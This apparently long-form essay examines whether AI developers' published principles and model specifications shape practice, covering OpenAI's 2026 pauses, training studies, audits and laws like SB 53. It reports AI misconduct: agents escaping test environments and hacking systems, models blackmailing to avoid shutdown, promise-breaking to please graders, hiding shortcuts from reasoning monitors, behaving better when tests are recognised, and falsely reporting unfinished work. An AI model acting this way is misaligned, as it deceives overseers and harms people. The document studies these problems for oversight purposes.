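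Box-ticking of this kind is not a counterexample to embodiment as defined here, because a review that never changes a decision fails the counterfactual test. But outsiders can see procedures much more easily than their effects. A review that rejects nothing may have no effect, or it may lead engineers to prepare carefully because they know it is coming. Researchers could learn more by planting a known fault and checking whether auditors find it.

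### OpenAI's reviews and pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes how it now controls its most capable models. Parts of this account would suit Larkfield.

OpenAI divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to outsiders. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to wider use, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The review before employee use may matter as much as the one before release. Once employees use a model, it has access to the internet, OpenAI's source code and its internal messages, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).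 The earlier review is one answer to METR's complaint that tests before release come too late.

OpenAI also wants stronger arguments before training continues. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes safety cases as comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, like those used in other safety-critical industries. A developer that has to make a safety case must explain why it is safe to continue, whereas under a looser system somebody else may have to show that it is dangerous. But OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. They are better described as a goal it is working towards than as a practice it has adopted.

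OpenAI's main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, has an internal Safety Advisory Group recommend safeguards. The company's leaders can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees these decisions. OpenAI therefore falls somewhere between the two invented developers, because its advisers have a formal role but the leaders who can reject their advice also run the business.

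Developers also make decisions that set back their own work. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks, the first time it had paused any development over safety concerns. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had judged an unreleased model, Astra, to pose a "Critical" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, which had committed the company to pausing when a model reached that level. On its face, this meets the counterfactual test, because the developer paused when a model reached a threshold set in advance.

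OpenAI's September pause lasted much longer than the incident that prompted it. An agent working on a training task exploited a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and staff stopped the job after two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it investigated and added two barriers. By November it also had a system that could halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

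During that pause OpenAI also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers had raised concerns. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Some of the burden is also ongoing, because the monitoring announced in August takes a considerable amount of computing power, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

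These decisions are much better evidence than a published principle, because a developer that only wanted to look careful could have issued a statement and carried on training. They show that by the autumn of 2026 somebody at OpenAI had the power to stop expensive work for safety reasons and used it.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI's principles were the reason. By August the company had already suffered the Hugging Face incident. It told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to the incident, but also that the incident had underlined the urgency. In September it announced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra just after disclosing that agents had accessed government websites without authorisation, and the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. OpenAI was also heading for a stock market listing, and investors might welcome signs of caution. An outsider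 who sees only the pauses cannot tell whether the company would have paused without a written rule, or whether it would have followed the rule without any publicity. Similarly, if Larkfield's largest customer had objected too, nobody could tell from the delay alone whether Larkfield's principles were the reason for it.

Outsiders also know little about the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet, or about what allowed training to resume. OpenAI had said it would resume "only when we are confident" in additional safeguards, which leaves open how much confidence is enough and who must have it. The problem extends beyond OpenAI. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post about the earlier pause in staff use of the long-running model, reports a search of the literature on what must be true before a developer resumes work. The search found no numbers and no solid framework, apart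 from a set of security levels for protecting a model from theft. A rule that specifies when to stop but not when to restart constrains a developer much less than it seems to. OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework at the time of the August pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

Records of disagreement would help most in showing whether OpenAI's principles are embodied in its practice. The case would be far stronger if minutes showed that the head of product had wanted to continue and the Safety Advisory Group had prevailed. OpenAI publishes some safety incidents, and any employee can propose one for disclosure, but the same advisory group settles disputes about what to publish. In November the company admitted assessors from four outside organisations. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI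 announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She also said that none could read the company's internal messages, where such disagreements would presumably appear. OpenAI replied that it expected to deepen these relationships over time.

### Law in place of good principles

A selfish developer might still test its models properly if the law made carelessness expensive enough, just as a driver who doesn't care about anyone else may keep to the speed limit because of the cameras. On this view, the public should rely on courts and regulators and stop worrying about what developers believe.

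On 18 November 2026, EconoTimes reported that California had sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped testing environments, and that the state was asking a court to order safeguards. Whatever the court decides, the lawsuit gives other developers a reason to check the barriers around their own testing environments.

How well liability works depends largely on whether anyone can trace the harm. Suppose a safety test costs a developer €40 million, and skipping it creates a 10% chance of causing €500 million of damage. If the developer would always have to pay for the damage, skipping the test has an expected cost of €50 million, so even a selfish developer runs it. If victims could trace the damage to the model only half the time, the expected cost falls to €25 million and the selfish developer skips the test. A company also can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more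 than the company is worth. Liability is therefore weakest in some of the cases the first premise is about, where outsiders can't see what went wrong.

Regulation can avoid some of these problems by requiring precautions before any harm occurs, but it does so by changing how developers make decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, sets out how the company assesses and reduces the risks covered by California's law and the EU's AI Act. If such a law makes a developer delay a model it would otherwise have released, the developer has embodied a principle, even though the law required it to. OpenAI is asking Congress for mandatory national safety requirements.

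The legal objection succeeds against the argument's conclusion as stated, because the principle doesn't have to be the developer's own. Nobody has to believe in it sincerely, either, which fits Hawley's account of trust. But a developer that follows the principle only because the law requires it will stop when enforcement weakens, so people who trust it are really depending on the regulator.

### Following a bad principle faithfully

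Biddle and colleagues point out that a charge of ethics washing does not depend on whether the advertised values are good. A company can be innocent of ethics washing and still be dangerous. Suppose a third developer has the rule "Never let a competitor stay ahead for more than a month". Its staff keep excellent records, and its board enforces the rule even when that means cancelling holidays and skipping safety tests. Several models would have come out later without the rule, so the developer easily passes the counterfactual test, but people have good reason to expect it to be reckless.

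Less extreme cases are probably more common. Larkfield could keep every part of its procedure and raise the threshold from 20 to 60. The developer of the holiday assistant could apply a "partners first" policy without exception. Or a developer could follow a sensible principle but use a test that measures the wrong thing. Embodying a principle in development practice is therefore not enough to warrant trust. People also need reason to think the principle is adequate and the developer can apply it competently.

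Following a principle closely also doesn't settle who should have set it. Larkfield's board could enforce its threshold perfectly without ever asking the people who would bear the risk. Amugongo and colleagues, by contrast, want developers to work with the affected communities throughout development.

Whether principles must be embodied in development practice depends on what people are trusting. This isn't necessary for a tumour detector that independent testers check well. It comes much closer to being necessary when people trust the developer of a general-purpose model to make costly decisions they will never see, provided that principles set by law count as well as the developer's own.

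The best remaining counterexample is a developer with no rules whose founder would stop any dangerous launch, whatever the consequences. She may well deserve trust, and her colleagues may know her well enough to trust her. But a stranger has very little evidence of what she would do, and she might sell the company next year.

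## Whether a model's published values govern what it does

A developer can follow its principles faithfully and still produce a model that doesn't follow them. Programmers can't write a rule into a modern AI model and have it applied, as they can in ordinary software, because the model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training adjusts automatically. A model specification therefore has to affect behaviour indirectly, through several steps, any of which can fail.

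### From document to behaviour

Suppose Larkfield, the careful developer, publishes a specification containing the sentence "The model tells users plainly when it has not done what they asked." A user then asks the model to email invoices to her 40 clients, and three of the addresses don't work. If the sentence governs what the model does, the model will tell her about those three.

The process starts with the document, which may be vague or contain conflicting instructions. If Larkfield's specification also tells the model not to bother users with minor details, somebody has to decide whether three unsent invoices are minor. Anthropic calls its constitution "the final authority" on how its model Claude should behave, and says that any other training or instruction should be consistent with it. The constitution therefore takes precedence over other guidance, but people still have to interpret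 it.

Larkfield then turns the document into training data. It might use a model to write thousands of conversations in which an assistant admits a failure, and train its new model to imitate them. If the conversations are only about wrong answers, the new model may learn to admit mistakes in conversation but not to mention that an email wasn't delivered.

The model next goes through reinforcement learning. It attempts many tasks, a grader (usually automated) scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader reads only the model's final message, a false "All 40 invoices sent" may score higher than an accurate report, and training will then reward behaviour that conflicts with the specification.

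Before release, Larkfield tests the model on 1,000 tasks in which something goes wrong and counts how often the model reports the problem. The count will be misleading if the tasks are too similar to the training examples, or if the model behaves differently because it detects the test.

Finally, people use the model for jobs that last hours, with software that no test included and extra instructions from their employers. Larkfield may also retrain it next month.

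Later steps don't necessarily catch earlier mistakes. If the people who write the training examples and those who write the tests both assume that three unsent invoices are minor, the model will pass every test and the user still won't hear about them.

### How far training carries over

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several developers sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause in *Teaching Claude Why*. They note that nearly all of Claude's safety training at the time had consisted of chats without tools such as email, and they think that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about AIs that behave badly.

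The researchers gave copies of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, different kinds of extra training. They then measured how often each copy misbehaved in scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The sizes below are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Extra training | Size | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
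| Near-copies in which the AI also reasons about its values | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice conversations look quite unlike the test, because the user faces the dilemma and the AI only has to advise. Yet they worked as well as a set of near-copies of the test that was 28 times larger.

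The last two kinds of training produced similar rates, but they differed in a separate automated audit that Kutasov and colleagues ran on a wider range of misconduct. Training on near-copies did not reduce misconduct in that audit, while the model trained on advice did best overall. Kutasov and colleagues call training on near-copies risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without making it much rarer. Anthropic saw something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had trained on near-copies. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than later Claude models in situations far from its training.

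The constitution seems to have contributed to the success of the advice conversations. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the relevant section of the constitution, and when the researchers skipped this step, the misbehaviour rate rose from about 1% to 19%. This is unusually direct evidence that a published document can affect what a model does, although rewriting the answers to fit another thoughtful document might have helped as much.

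In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. The stories were not specifically about blackmail, but the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, which is still nearly one in five. In related experiments, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Anthropic combines several methods when it trains its products, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on these tests. Kutasov and colleagues say this score does not guarantee safety in every situation.

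OpenAI had less success with a similar idea. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports early results from training a model on documents about either well-behaved or badly behaved AIs. The two kinds of document led to similar scores on realistic tests of chats and agents. Documents about badly behaved AIs did make behaviour worse in settings that resembled the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. OpenAI's model, documents and tests differed from Anthropic's, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other. But OpenAI's results do suggest that a developer can't assume the method will work on its own model.

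Seven months after Kutasov and colleagues published their results, Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, gave a more pessimistic summary in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey wrote that alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developer intends, "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

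These views are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training carries over to very different situations, but their own training on near-copies did not. So a developer who says "we trained the model on our specification" has told the public rather little. The public also needs to know whether the model's behaviour improved in situations unlike the training.

### Pleasing the grader

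A model can do what its specification says for a reason that won't last, like the sexist employer who fears sanctions. For example, a model may be honest only because it expects its grader to reward honesty.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this on OpenAI's model o3. They took versions saved early and late in a training run meant only to improve the model's abilities, with no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other's implied the reverse. They then gave each copy coding tasks that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

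| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model that followed OpenAI's leaders would have shown the opposite pattern, because the documents always gave the leaders the contrary preference.

The late version also followed the grader's supposed preferences more often on trivial matters, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests, successive versions of o3 increasingly followed those preferences over the preferences of users or OpenAI's leaders. The results changed comparatively little when the documents described conflicts between other authorities.

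These results show that an honesty test can mislead a developer about the effect of training. Suppose a developer had tested only the copies that expected the grader to reward honesty. The late version broke its promise 9% of the time and the early one 24%, so the developer would have concluded that training had made the model more honest. In fact, the late version's honesty depended much more than the early version's on what it thought would earn a reward. The results don't show how often a released model breaks promises, because these versions had no safety training and the researchers had planted their beliefs.

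Many tests can't distinguish models that merely please graders from models that share their developer's values. According to Højmark and colleagues, this also makes grader-pleasing hard to remove, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader wants will score well in training too.

### What written reasoning can hide

Developers also look for misconduct in the reasoning that many models write out before they act. For example, if a model writes that checking whether all the invoices went out would take too long, so it will just tell the user they did, a monitor can catch it. This works only as long as the model keeps writing such things down.

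*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means scoring well without doing the task as intended, for instance by writing a program that passes the grader's checks but doesn't work. The figures come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small, and no product came out of it.

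During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the grader had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly level, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

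If the signs in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, the model took about 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The shortcuts it didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46, while those it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. The 61% fall in vocabulary therefore greatly exaggerates even the fall in shortcuts that the model mentioned. A developer that monitored only the vocabulary would have reported a large improvement while the model's conduct was getting worse.

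Google cites this case to explain why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. Other developers can avoid the same mistake, but written reasoning may become less informative anyway. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Clean reasoning from a 2026 model is therefore weaker evidence of good conduct than clean reasoning from its predecessors.

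### When a model recognises a test

In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the researcher Neel Nanda recalls that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had become much better at realising when it was being tested. It scored 0% on Anthropic's tests for misconduct, so it at first seemed to have solved the problem of misaligned AI. When researchers weakened the internal signal associated with recognising tests, the rate of misconduct rose to 8%.

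Test results are a good guide to how a model behaves elsewhere only if the model treats tests and ordinary work alike. Suppose a model misbehaves on 2% of the tasks it takes to be real and on none that it takes to be tests. If it recognises 950 of 1,000 test tasks as tests, it misbehaves on about one of the other 50, and the developer reports a rate of 0.1%. If the model takes all its ordinary work to be real, it misbehaves there at 20 times the reported rate. Running 10,000 more tests of the same kind would make the developer more certain of the wrong figure.

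This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone. People also drive more carefully when they see a police car, often without thinking about it.

Recognising that a scenario is artificial could also make a model look worse than it is. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude sometimes treated the blackmail test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way a story about an AI might go. If so, some of the blackmail may have been closer to fiction than to what the model would do in a real office. Signs that a model recognised a test therefore make its score less informative, whether the score was good or bad, but they don't show that the model is secretly bad.

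### What models say they value

A user learns little by asking a model whether it values honesty, because nearly every model will answer yes, just as nearly every developer publishes a commitment to safety.

Stated values have some connection with conduct. Kutasov and colleagues trained a series of models on documents about the constitution. The models that recalled its contents better also tended to give better answers to open-ended questions about values and to do better on the blackmail test, so they had apparently not just memorised the text.

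But even Claude Opus 4.5 answered differently when researchers asked "What does Claude think?" instead of "What do you think?" Kutasov and colleagues take this to mean that the model had not fully identified with the character the constitution describes. A similar change in wording affected behavior in a test that gave Claude Sonnet 4 a chance to sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved significantly more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Businesses often rename the models they build on, so it matters whether newer models still have this weakness.

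Conversations with real users avoid some of the problems of tests. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) analyses 300,000 of them. Anthropic had earlier found more than 3,000 distinct values in Claude's responses. To compare models and languages, it now reduces these to four scales, one of which runs from emotional warmth to rigour. The scales measure the values that Claude's answers express, which matter when, for example, somebody asks whether to take a new job. They are less informative about agents, because an agent could write thoughtfully about honesty and still report unfinished work as finished.

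Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* documents failures of this second kind. It describes AI models doing real work that sometimes wrote reports convincing reviewers they had accomplished something when they hadn't. Occasionally this happened even when the reviewer, also an AI, had instructions to look for exactly that type of cheating. This is one person's experience and gives no rate, but it concerns real tasks, and Larkfield's sentence about unfinished work is supposed to prevent this behavior.

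The promise-breaking experiment by Højmark and colleagues is a stricter test of whether a model does what it says, because the model had made a specific promise and the researchers could check whether it kept it. They could count broken promises without settling whether a model can be committed to anything.

### What a specification adds

Anthropic describes an incident in which a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used software library, rejected code from an autonomous AI agent. The agent responded by publishing a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. A specification helps to work out what went wrong, though most people would call this bad behaviour without consulting one. If the underlying model's specification rules out such attacks, the model departed from it, and the developer should look for the fault in its training. If the specification permits them,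 the model may have worked as intended, and the complaint is about the values themselves. If the person running the agent told it to be ruthless, the specification should make clear whether the model ought to have obeyed.

A specification is even more useful in less obvious cases. When a model refuses to discuss a medicine, or lists one company's hotels first, users can't tell from the behaviour alone whether the developer wanted it. A published document gives users and auditors a standard to compare the behaviour with. If the document is precise enough for someone to show a breach, it also serves as a contract for a general-purpose model that would otherwise have hardly any.

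How much the developer owes its users depends on how it presents the document. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect its constitution, and promises to be open about the differences. If Claude fails to mention three unsent invoices, Anthropic has missed an aim but not necessarily broken a promise. It would break its promise if it discovered that such failures were common and didn't disclose them. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists a report from October 2026 on unintended actions by Claude in evaluations and internal use, the sort of disclosure the promise requires.

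Publishing a specification doesn't show that the model meets it. In all the cases above, a model with the same published values could have behaved well or badly. For deciding whether to trust a model to follow its specification, the document itself and what the model says about it are weak evidence. Results from situations unlike the model's training are better evidence, especially if the model had no reason to think it was being graded. Records of what the model did in real use are better still, if people checked the work and not just the model's report of it.

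## How outsiders can check what developers say

Developers hold most records of what their models did in real use, along with the minutes of release decisions and the results of tests that went badly. Outsiders see what the developers choose to show them. Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded in September 2026 that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

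### Evidence that is hard to fake

Evidence helps people recognise a trustworthy developer only if an untrustworthy one would struggle to produce it. Brackley, the invented developer with a limit of 20 on a test of biological risk, first scored 23, then reran the test twice, until its average was exactly 20. The table lists six kinds of evidence, roughly from easiest to hardest to fake, and what outsiders might learn from each about Brackley's launch.

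| Evidence | What outsiders could learn | What Brackley could still hide |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Brackley "takes biological risk seriously" | Everything else |
| Self-reported test | The model scored 20 | The 23, and the reason for the extra runs |
| Document open to challenge | The 20 is an average of three runs, and critics can ask why | Whatever the document leaves out |
| Outside test | A laboratory's own run gives 22 | Who decided to launch, and any model the laboratory never receives |
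| Audit with access to internal records | All three scores, and the messages about running the test again | Conversations that nobody wrote down |
| Duty backed by penalties | Whatever the law makes Brackley report | Whatever it expects nobody to discover |

In the first two rows, Brackley misleads people by choosing what to mention, without having to say anything false, so a detailed document is better evidence than a bare score. But publishing detail is risky for honest developers too. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* points out that a developer that documents its system's weaknesses gives a list of them to regulators, competitors and anyone who might sue, while a developer that says little avoids these risks. Buyers who can't tell good systems from bad ones then discount everybody's claims, as buyers of used cars do when any car might be a "lemon".

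When outsiders test a model, the developer can't choose which score to report, but these tests are better at finding dangers than at ruling them out. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) says evaluations are extremely likely to miss some threats or fail to draw out everything a model can do. Testers do better if they can study a version without safety training, or retrain the model to bring out dangerous abilities. Only the developer can give them that access, so they still need the developer's cooperation to test thoroughly.

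The penalties in the last row make the other kinds of evidence harder to fake, though they are not evidence themselves. The same test score is more credible when an executive signs it under threat of a fine than when it appears in a press release. But a good voluntary audit may reveal more than a legal duty that nobody enforces.

### From verifiable claims to audits

Much of the current thinking about audits goes back to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), which called on developers to move from principles to verifiable claims. As the paper puts it, nobody trusts an aircraft manufacturer because of its publicity campaigns about safety. A verifiable claim is a statement that could turn out to be false and that people can support or dispute with evidence. "We care deeply about safety" hardly qualifies, but a developer could make a verifiable claim by saying,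 "An outside laboratory repeated the test, and we used the higher score."

"Toward Trustworthy AI Development", a 2020 report, proposed three groups of tools. Institutions could help through audits, shared reports of incidents and rewards for people who find flaws. Software could record how someone built a system and what it did, for use after an accident. Hardware could measure how much computing power a project had used, so that outsiders could check the developer's account of it. On audits, the report recommended only a task force to study how to conduct and fund them. It also warned that some important claims can't be verified, and that a developer's trustworthiness depends partly on its values and on what recourse it gives the people it affects.

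*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes a much more specific proposal. Outside experts with deep access to confidential information would verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and would judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. These auditors would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would examine the whole company, including models that only its employees use. They could study a model's internals, how the developer trained it and how the developer divided its computing power. They could also read records of decisions and interview staff, so at Brackley they could ask who had wanted a second run.

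Brundage and colleagues propose grading audits at four levels of assurance. The first is the best of current practice. The second, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, relies less on what the company says. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, and only at the fourth could auditors rule out significant deception by the company. A determined developer could therefore still fool an auditor today, but this would be much harder than fooling the public. Brackley, for example, would need to falsify its records and persuade several employees to lie.

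To reduce the risk of capture, Brundage and colleagues would require developers and auditors to disclose their financial ties, and would standardise contracts so that developers couldn't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, and for cooling-off periods when people move between developers and auditors. Similar moves are common elsewhere in this small field. Among the contributors to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, one has since joined Anthropic, one has joined OpenAI and one works for the state's emergency services office, which receives developers' incident reports. Nothing suggests that this affected their work, but an auditor who hopes for a job at Anthropic would have a conflict of interest when auditing it.

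The developer's board and executives, and in some cases a regulator, would see the full audit. The public would get a summary or a redacted version. Most people would therefore have to trust the auditor, and Brundage and colleagues want a separate body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want audit findings to lapse automatically once their assumptions no longer hold, because a finding can become misleading within days of a change to the model.

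*Closing the AI Trust Gap*, from July 2026, argues for certifying results as well as good procedure. It compares ten existing instruments, including the EU's AI Act and several voluntary standards, and finds that none requires evidence that an AI system benefits the people it serves. Its proposed certificate would have tiers, like those of the LEED scheme for green buildings, and higher tiers would require stronger evidence of benefit. Certification could spread without a law if large customers demanded it, which is how SOC 2, a voluntary standard for protecting customers' data, became close to compulsory for many suppliers. Connecticut has created a pilot programme in which independent organisations check AI systems against goals set by the state.

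Evidence of benefit would help a hospital choose between two AI systems that read scans. But a single label for safety, openness and benefit could mislead people, because whether trust is warranted depends on the specific promise. For example, a tutoring system might raise exam results while its developer conceals a data leak. A useful certificate would have to name the promises it covers.

### Evaluators inside the laboratory

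A version of the audit had started by autumn 2026. That September, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says they can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about its release, talk to staff and check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic acknowledges in the same announcement that there are no standards yet for what these evaluators may see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

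According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't publish all its evidence because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people, so it shows the evidence to evaluators, who publish their conclusions. METR, an evaluation organisation, began receiving this kind of access in October.

The first results show both the value and the weakness of this arrangement. In August, Anthropic published a report on the risks of letting AI automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Its willingness to publish this suggests that METR was not there only to approve Anthropic's claims. In a companion piece, *Independent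 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to say that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, so readers can tell how much they have to take on trust.

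Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR itself acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges doubts that METR would meet the legal standard of independence for accountants, and adds that it has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. This last weakness seems the most serious. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. METR can find problems and publish its conclusions, which is valuable, but somebody else has to act on them.

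OpenAI's programme is narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also pledged employee-level access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the company's agreements with four outside assessors but concludes that the agreements fall short of that pledge.

More access would not solve every problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that talk of auditing is premature, because developers make few structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, and no settled method exists for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An auditor can establish that Brackley ran its test three times, but not that a score of 20 is safe if nobody knows what score is dangerous. For now, evaluators are probably better at checking whether developers keep their promises than whether those promises are enough.

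### When a false statement breaks the law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It lets large developers write their own safety frameworks but requires them to publish and follow them. A developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about whether it is following its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Ziosi and colleagues describe the approach as "trust but verify" because the state relies on developers to design suitable precautions and gives public bodies the power to check what developers say.

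Brackley's record of its launch reads "Passed after further testing", which is literally true. The attorney general would have a fairly strong case if Brackley had promised in its framework that the first score would count, but a weak one if it had promised only "thorough testing". A law that makes promises binding therefore gives developers a reason to promise less, unless it also sets a minimum level of precision. Ziosi and colleagues list the amount of detail in frameworks among the choices that will affect how well the law works.

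The $1 million fine is also small. Larkfield, the careful developer, lost an estimated €40 million in sales by delaying its model. A developer that cared only about money would rather pay the fine than lose that much, even if it were certain to be caught. Bad publicity may well deter it more than the fine.

Other gaps have appeared in practice. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hacking incident, an omission that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, considers a mistake. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied them. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes late amendments that narrowed the group of employees the law protects.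 Whistleblower protection matters because an employee might be the only person able to tell the public about Brackley's first score.

New York and Illinois have since passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them with California's. New York's RAISE Act requires developers to report a serious safety incident within 72 hours. It allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, and false statements count as violations. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has enforced it yet.

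The European Union can impose much larger fines. Its AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. The Commission can also fine a developer for giving misleading information in reply to a formal request. A code of practice from July 2025 explains how developers can meet their duties. For the most capable models, its measures include a safety framework, a report to the regulator on each model and, with some exceptions, outside evaluation. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the Act.

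Older consumer law can also make companies liable for exaggerated claims about AI. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose claims are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. In 2025 it took action against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. Independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text. The FTC needed a precise claim and someone able to test it, but no AI-specific law. It usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can fine one for violating the order that follows.

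A ban on deception alone gives developers a reason to say nothing. SB 53 and similar laws improve on consumer law mainly by also requiring developers to disclose information. It is harder to predict how firmly courts will apply the ban on misleading statements about frameworks. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI may not settle the question, because it concerns agents that escaped from their tests.

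### Amodei's proposals and who would benefit

In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would go well beyond these laws. Stanton (2026) describes the details in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Developers would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test every frontier model, and the government could block its training or release under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions. Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators. The proposal would also limit how far AI can speed up its own development and how fast the whole industry advances.

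Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", since a single careless developer could endanger the public. His proposal would also address much of Gyges's complaint, because Anthropic could no longer send its evaluators away.

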